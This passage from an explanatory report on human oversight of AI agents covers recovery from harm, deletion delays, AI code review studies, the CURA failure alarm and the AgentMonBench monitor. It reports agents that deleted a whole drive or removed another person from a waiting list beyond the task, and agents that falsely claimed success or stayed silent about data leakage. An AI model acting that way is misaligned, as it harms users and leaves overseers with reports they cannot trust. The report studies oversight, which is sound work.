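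Undoing a mistake is less reliable than noticing or stopping it because it depends on what the mistake left intact. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent deleted everything on the drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database.

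Other effects can't be undone because they involve other people. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Even if the user had stopped the agent immediately after the removal, they couldn't have repaired the damage.

### What people want from a repair

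When a mistake can be repaired, there may be several ways to do it. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, give the example of an agent that installs a software update from a hacked server, and the computer then starts taking part in attacks on others. The agent could disconnect the computer, which is quick but may leave the malicious software in place. Or it could erase the disk, reinstall everything and change all the passwords, which is thorough but takes the user much longer.

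To find out which recovery plans people prefer, the researchers had a language model invent harmful situations and write recovery plans for them. Twenty people with programming skills compared some of these plans and explained their choices. The researchers used these explanations to draw up eight criteria, including speed, focus, thoroughness and avoiding new harm. Then 230 people rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each of 1,130 pairs.

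They generally preferred fast plans that dealt narrowly with the problem, even if those plans were less thorough or did less to prevent problems in the long term. Communication and consulting the user mattered more in scenarios about mental health support, while speed mattered more in scenarios about city traffic.

However, people often disagreed. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.15. If people chose the first and second plan equally often, two raters would agree on half the pairs by chance, and this kappa would mean they agreed on about 58%.

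Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but some of it may also come from hasty judgments or from pairs of plans that were about equally good. The raters read about invented damage to someone else's computer, and people whose own passwords are at risk might well care more about thoroughness.

The researchers used these preferences to train a model that picks the best of ten recovery plans written by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested it on 50 tasks in which an agent had already caused harm, such as by posting employees' personal data in a public chat channel. People preferred the repairs made with the selection model to those the Claude-based agent made without it, by an estimated 67% to 33%.

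That percentage measures which repair people preferred, not how often the repair worked. Deleting the chat message, for example, doesn't help with colleagues who have already read it. The tests also began by telling the agent that harm had occurred, so they don't cover noticing it.

### Waiting before an irreversible action

A delay can give users time to stop an action that would otherwise take effect too quickly. Suppose a storage service waits ten minutes before it carries out an agent's request to delete a database, and notifies the user straight away. If the deletion takes nine seconds, the user has just over ten minutes to stop it instead of nine seconds. A user who needs two minutes to see the message, one to understand it and 30 seconds to cancel would be in time, but one who is away for an hour would still be too late.

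Unlike an approval prompt, a delay lets the action go ahead if the user does nothing. It therefore interrupts less work, but it doesn't protect a user who misses the notification.

Longer delays prevent more mistakes, but correct actions have to wait too. Let *p* be the share of deletions that are wrong, *F*(*h*) the share of wrong deletions that users cancel within a delay of *h*, and *D* the cost of a wrong deletion. If *C*(*h*) is the average cost of holding up a deletion, the delay is worthwhile when

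$$p \times F(h) \times D > C(h)$$

In an invented example, one deletion in 200 is wrong and repairing it takes ten hours of work:

| Delay | Wrong deletions canceled in time | Repair time saved per deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 0.6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 1.8 minutes |
| 1 hour | 80% | 2.4 minutes |
| 24 hours | 95% | 2.9 minutes |

A ten-minute delay is worthwhile here if it sets work back by less than 1.8 minutes per deletion. That is likely if the agent can do something else in the meantime, but not if an employee has to wait for it to finish. Extending the delay from one hour to 24 hours saves only about another half a minute per deletion. The real percentages could be much lower, since users in the studies described earlier often missed errors even when they had time to look.

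Some deletions are also urgent. If the agent is removing a file of customer data that someone published by mistake, a ten-minute delay leaves the data public for ten more minutes.

A trash folder avoids part of this drawback, because a deleted file disappears from view immediately but the user still has, say, 30 days to notice a mistake and recover it. This doesn't help if the agent can empty the trash itself, so the service has to enforce a waiting period that the agent has no permission to change or bypass.

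## Tools and working practices that help reviewers find errors

A waiting period or a trash folder gives users more time to notice a mistake, but they still have to notice it. Software can help, for example by reviewing an agent's code or raising an alarm during a run, and teams can change how they review. Each aid should be judged by whether people who use it catch more errors, or catch them sooner. Testing a tool alone can't show this, because someone has to read its warning, believe it and act on it.

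### What an automated reviewer finds by itself

CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tests AI agents that review code. Its public part contains 1,000 past code changes from 98 GitHub projects, each with one known bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and people discovered the other half afterward. The agent gets the project as it was at the time of the change, with no hint that anything is wrong, and writes a ranked list of comments. Three language models then vote on whether any comment describes the known bug.

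The best agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its top five comments for 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The average of the two rates was 71.9%. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, reached 47.7%.

No developer read the comments, so these scores don't measure how often people detect bugs. Someone who read only the first comment on each change would have seen the known bug in 48.3% and 36.2% of cases. The agent wrote about six comments per change, and the scores don't show how many of the other comments were wrong.

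The paper adds that humans and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is a calculation, not the result of a trial. By construction, humans had caught all of the first half and none of the second, so

$$\frac{100\% + 64.2\%}{2} = 82.1\%$$

The calculation assumes that reviewers would search as carefully with the agent's comments as without them, and would accept every correct comment. If they only read the comments and stopped searching themselves, they could catch at most the 71.9% that the agent catches.

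On 800 further changes from two large company repositories, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% on GitHub. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found a similar limit in a very small test. AI reviewers caught every textbook error, such as a loop that stops one step early, but their detection rate for bugs that required knowledge of the field ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong interpolation method to estimate interest rates. In all five attempts, the reviewer reported a different problem and called the function correct.

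### What changes when people see the AI's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how developers review code with and without an automated review to start from. They planted 48 problems, ranging from wrong calculations to duplicated code, in 12 small programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. Developers wrote a third of the reviews without an initial review and a third starting from one by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as automated.

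| Starting point | Planted problems found (median) | Average time | Different lines criticized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 484 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 371 |
| Complete review | 100% | 57 minutes | 407 |

GPT-4's review did not help developers find more of the planted problems, although it identified 42% of them on average. Developers kept most of its comments and then focused mostly on the lines it had flagged. They reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were minor. Differences in time were not statistically significant.

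The experiment was small. In its regression, the odds of finding a planted problem were almost exactly the same with and without GPT-4, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard error runs from half to twice the odds without GPT-4. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The complete review shows that developers will adopt correct comments, so a reviewer as good as Claude Opus 5 might well help them catch more errors. But unlike real AI reviews, the complete review contained no false alarms.

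*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI models trained to criticize code. People working with such a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that measured how many bugs people catch with and without an AI code reviewer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at a Swedish company, compared showing developers an AI review at the start with giving them an assistant they could consult when they wanted. Developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, but doing so narrowed reviewers' attention in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

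### How developers respond to AI comments

There is much more data on what developers do with AI comments in ordinary work. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex from 341 Python projects. After excluding comments that only an AI had resolved, they counted 37,512 of the remaining 53,086 (71%) as useful because a person had marked the discussion as resolved or written that the problem was fixed.

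In their study of review conversations, Zhong and colleagues also found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those suggested by people. This is compatible with the earlier result on resolved comments, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved after fixing the problem in another way, or without changing anything.

Neither figure measures how many errors the comments helped people catch. An ignored comment may have identified a real bug or raised a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Most unresolved comments never received a reply, so nobody knows why developers left them unresolved.

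AI review doesn't clearly relieve overloaded reviewers. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. The most overloaded developers may be the most likely to use AI, which could hide a benefit.

### An alarm that adds up small signs of trouble

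Code review happens after a change is finished. To catch errors earlier, users need warnings while the agent is still working, and the agent itself is a poor source of them. In *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Qwen 3.7 Plus attempted 361 desktop tasks. It failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those.

Their alarm, also called CURA, watches the run from outside. At each step it combines six signals into a score, *S*. They include phrases such as "not working" in the agent's reasoning, unexpected changes on the screen and repeated visits to the same screen. A running total, *W*, then accumulates the scores:

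$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm goes off when the total, *W*, reaches a threshold (16.97 in the main test). One odd step with a score of 4 adds 3.5 to the total, and seven ordinary steps with a score of 0 bring it back to zero. If every step scores 1.5, the total grows by 1 each time and the alarm goes off at step 17. CURA therefore doesn't raise an alarm over a single odd step, but it does when an agent keeps having trouble.

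At this threshold, the alarm detected 42.3% of the failed runs, a median of 31 steps before they ended. It also went off in 6.6% of the successful runs. At the speed of the browser agent described earlier, 31 steps would take about six and a half minutes. But an alarm that sounds before a run ends can still come after the harm, for example if the agent deletes the wrong file at step 10 and the alarm sounds at step 40.

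How many alarms are real depends on how often the agent fails. If *f* is the share of runs that fail, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{0.423\,f}{0.423\,f + 0.066\,(1-f)}$$

About 20% of the runs failed in the test. For comparison, the table also shows an agent that fails 2% of the time, assuming that CURA's two rates stay the same:

| Per 10,000 runs | 20% fail | 2% fail |
|---|---|---|
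| Failed runs with an alarm | 846 | 85 |
| Successful runs with an alarm | 528 | 647 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 62% | 12% |

With the better agent, seven out of eight alarms are false. Users might stop responding to them, since people report fewer signals when real ones are rare. The alarm would still help someone who kept responding, because the 7% of runs with an alarm would include 42% of the failures.

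The two rates will probably change with the agent. When Kumar and colleagues applied the alarm to runs planned by a stronger model, the false-alarm rate tripled, so the threshold has to be reset for each agent. Much of the alarm's signal comes from the length of failing runs. An alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34% of failures, while CURA caught 41% on runs it had not been calibrated on, with a similar false-alarm rate. Users could apply the simpler rule without any software, by checking any run that takes unusually long.

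CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, 22% in browser tasks and none in document tasks. It misses failures that happen quickly and smoothly, so it would probably not detect an agent booking Sunday instead of Saturday without hesitating.

No people took part, and when the alarm went off, another AI, Claude Opus 5, provided a correction. In reruns of 70 failed tasks with a more sensitive threshold, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 tasks succeeded. A second attempt alone might have produced about 13 successes. A human supervisor might do better or worse, and would first have to work out what the agent was doing.

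### Finding choices the user never saw

In the code experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants checked the program, but many never obtained evidence that could reveal the defect. A monitor could help at this step by pointing to choices the agent made without telling the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well language models do this. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

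- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor has to find behavior in the code that the description no longer covers.
- In *SilentSwap*, they changed what the code does in ways that the existing tests don't catch, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

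In the real sessions, eight models reading the plain record pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Grouping related evidence before the models read it raised this range to 37% to 61%. With the plain record, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions but 42% on the longest third, where users would need the most help.

Choices that no user ever noticed are missing from these sessions, and a monitor might find those harder too.

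The researchers also connected their method to the coding agent Codex in five research tasks. In one, examples from the validation data had ended up in the training data, which made a model look better than it was. Codex didn't mention this when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it reported the problem and kept the original model. It also disclosed the main problem in the other four tasks, but the researchers had adapted all five from known failures. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether users make better decisions when they see such disclosures.

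### Committing to a judgment first

Reviewers could write their own comments before they see an AI's review if seeing it first narrows their search for errors. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order but did not test it. They note that it wouldn't save time, since reviewers would do all their usual work and then read the AI's comments. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI more often if they saw its decision before forming their own.

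*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, requiring people to answer questions before they can continue. The 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts by GPT-4o, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. All participants saw the AI's work before the questions, so the study did not test the effect of making a judgment before seeing that work.

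People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if questions. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so this doesn't show that forcing people to answer questions helps. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted errors most often.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgment. This analysis exactly reverses the order of all four groups, and the tasks with planted errors change from harder to easier. A swap of right and wrong answers in one of the analyses could explain the reversal, but Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss this. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

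### Planted errors, breaks and second reviewers

A team can plant known errors in ordinary work to measure what share of them its reviewers catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A team would need many planted errors for a precise figure. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The figure would also depend on which errors the team chose. The team also has to remove every planted error before the code goes into use.

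Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. If one change in 200 is faulty and the team plants an error in one in 20, reviewers meet errors 11 times as often. According to signal detection theory, they should then object more readily, which would catch more real errors but also raise more false alarms. EduPanel used planted errors only to measure detection, so it doesn't test this effect.

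Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's clock experiment, and rotating supervisors could have a similar effect. But a new supervisor first has to understand the run. If that takes 15 minutes and people swap every half hour, the supervisor will be catching up half the time. Changing supervisors only between runs would avoid this.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person resolved a given silent defect 39% of the time. If two people with the same success rates had worked independently, at least one of them would have resolved it about 59% of the time. The gain would be smaller if they made the same mistakes, or if each relied on the other to be careful.

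Mitchell and colleagues propose practices including deliberate interruptions, training to recognize fatigue, rotation, and ways to keep up the skills that checking requires, but did not test how much any of them helps.

### Overreliance on the aid

People may trust all these tools as uncritically as they trusted the agent. For example, developers stayed on the lines that GPT-4 had pointed to, and the display of requirements and check marks in the Magentic-UI study made people more confident in wrong results.

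Defenders of such aids can reply that people may miss more of what the aid overlooks and still catch more errors in total. Let *a* be the share of errors that the aid flags, *h*₁ the share of flagged errors that people accept as errors, and *h*₂ the share of unflagged errors that they find themselves. Then

$$\text{share caught} = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_2$$

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems, and developers kept 89% of its comments. If they kept the same share of its correct comments, those comments covered 37% of the planted problems. Developers' reviews covered 50% in total, so on that assumption they found about 22% of the problems that GPT-4 missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with a median. The problems that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder to find.

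If people relied entirely on an aid that flagged 72% of errors, and again accepted 89% of those, they would catch 64% of all errors, compared with the 50% they found alone. But nobody would catch the errors the aid missed, and in a company's own code those may be the ones that require the most knowledge of the project.

Studies outside programming show both effects. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases with and without an AI's recommendations. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI was right. On questions where it was wrong, accuracy did not rise significantly, and people adopted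 its wrong answers more than half the time.

The form of help seems to affect how well reviewers catch an AI's errors. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw only the evidence an AI had collected were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Other kinds of help, some of which included the verdict, made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

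In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Some got conventional explanations from an AI, and others got "evaluative" help, which gives evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high with evaluative help. If 20% were right with conventional explanations, for example, about 73% would be right with evaluative help. The confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 28 times.

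An AI code reviewer could similarly show an input and the program's output, and let the developer decide whether the output is wrong. In the billing task, for example, it could show that a fully refunded member still owes $50. The developer would then have the evidence that most participants in that experiment had to find for themselves.
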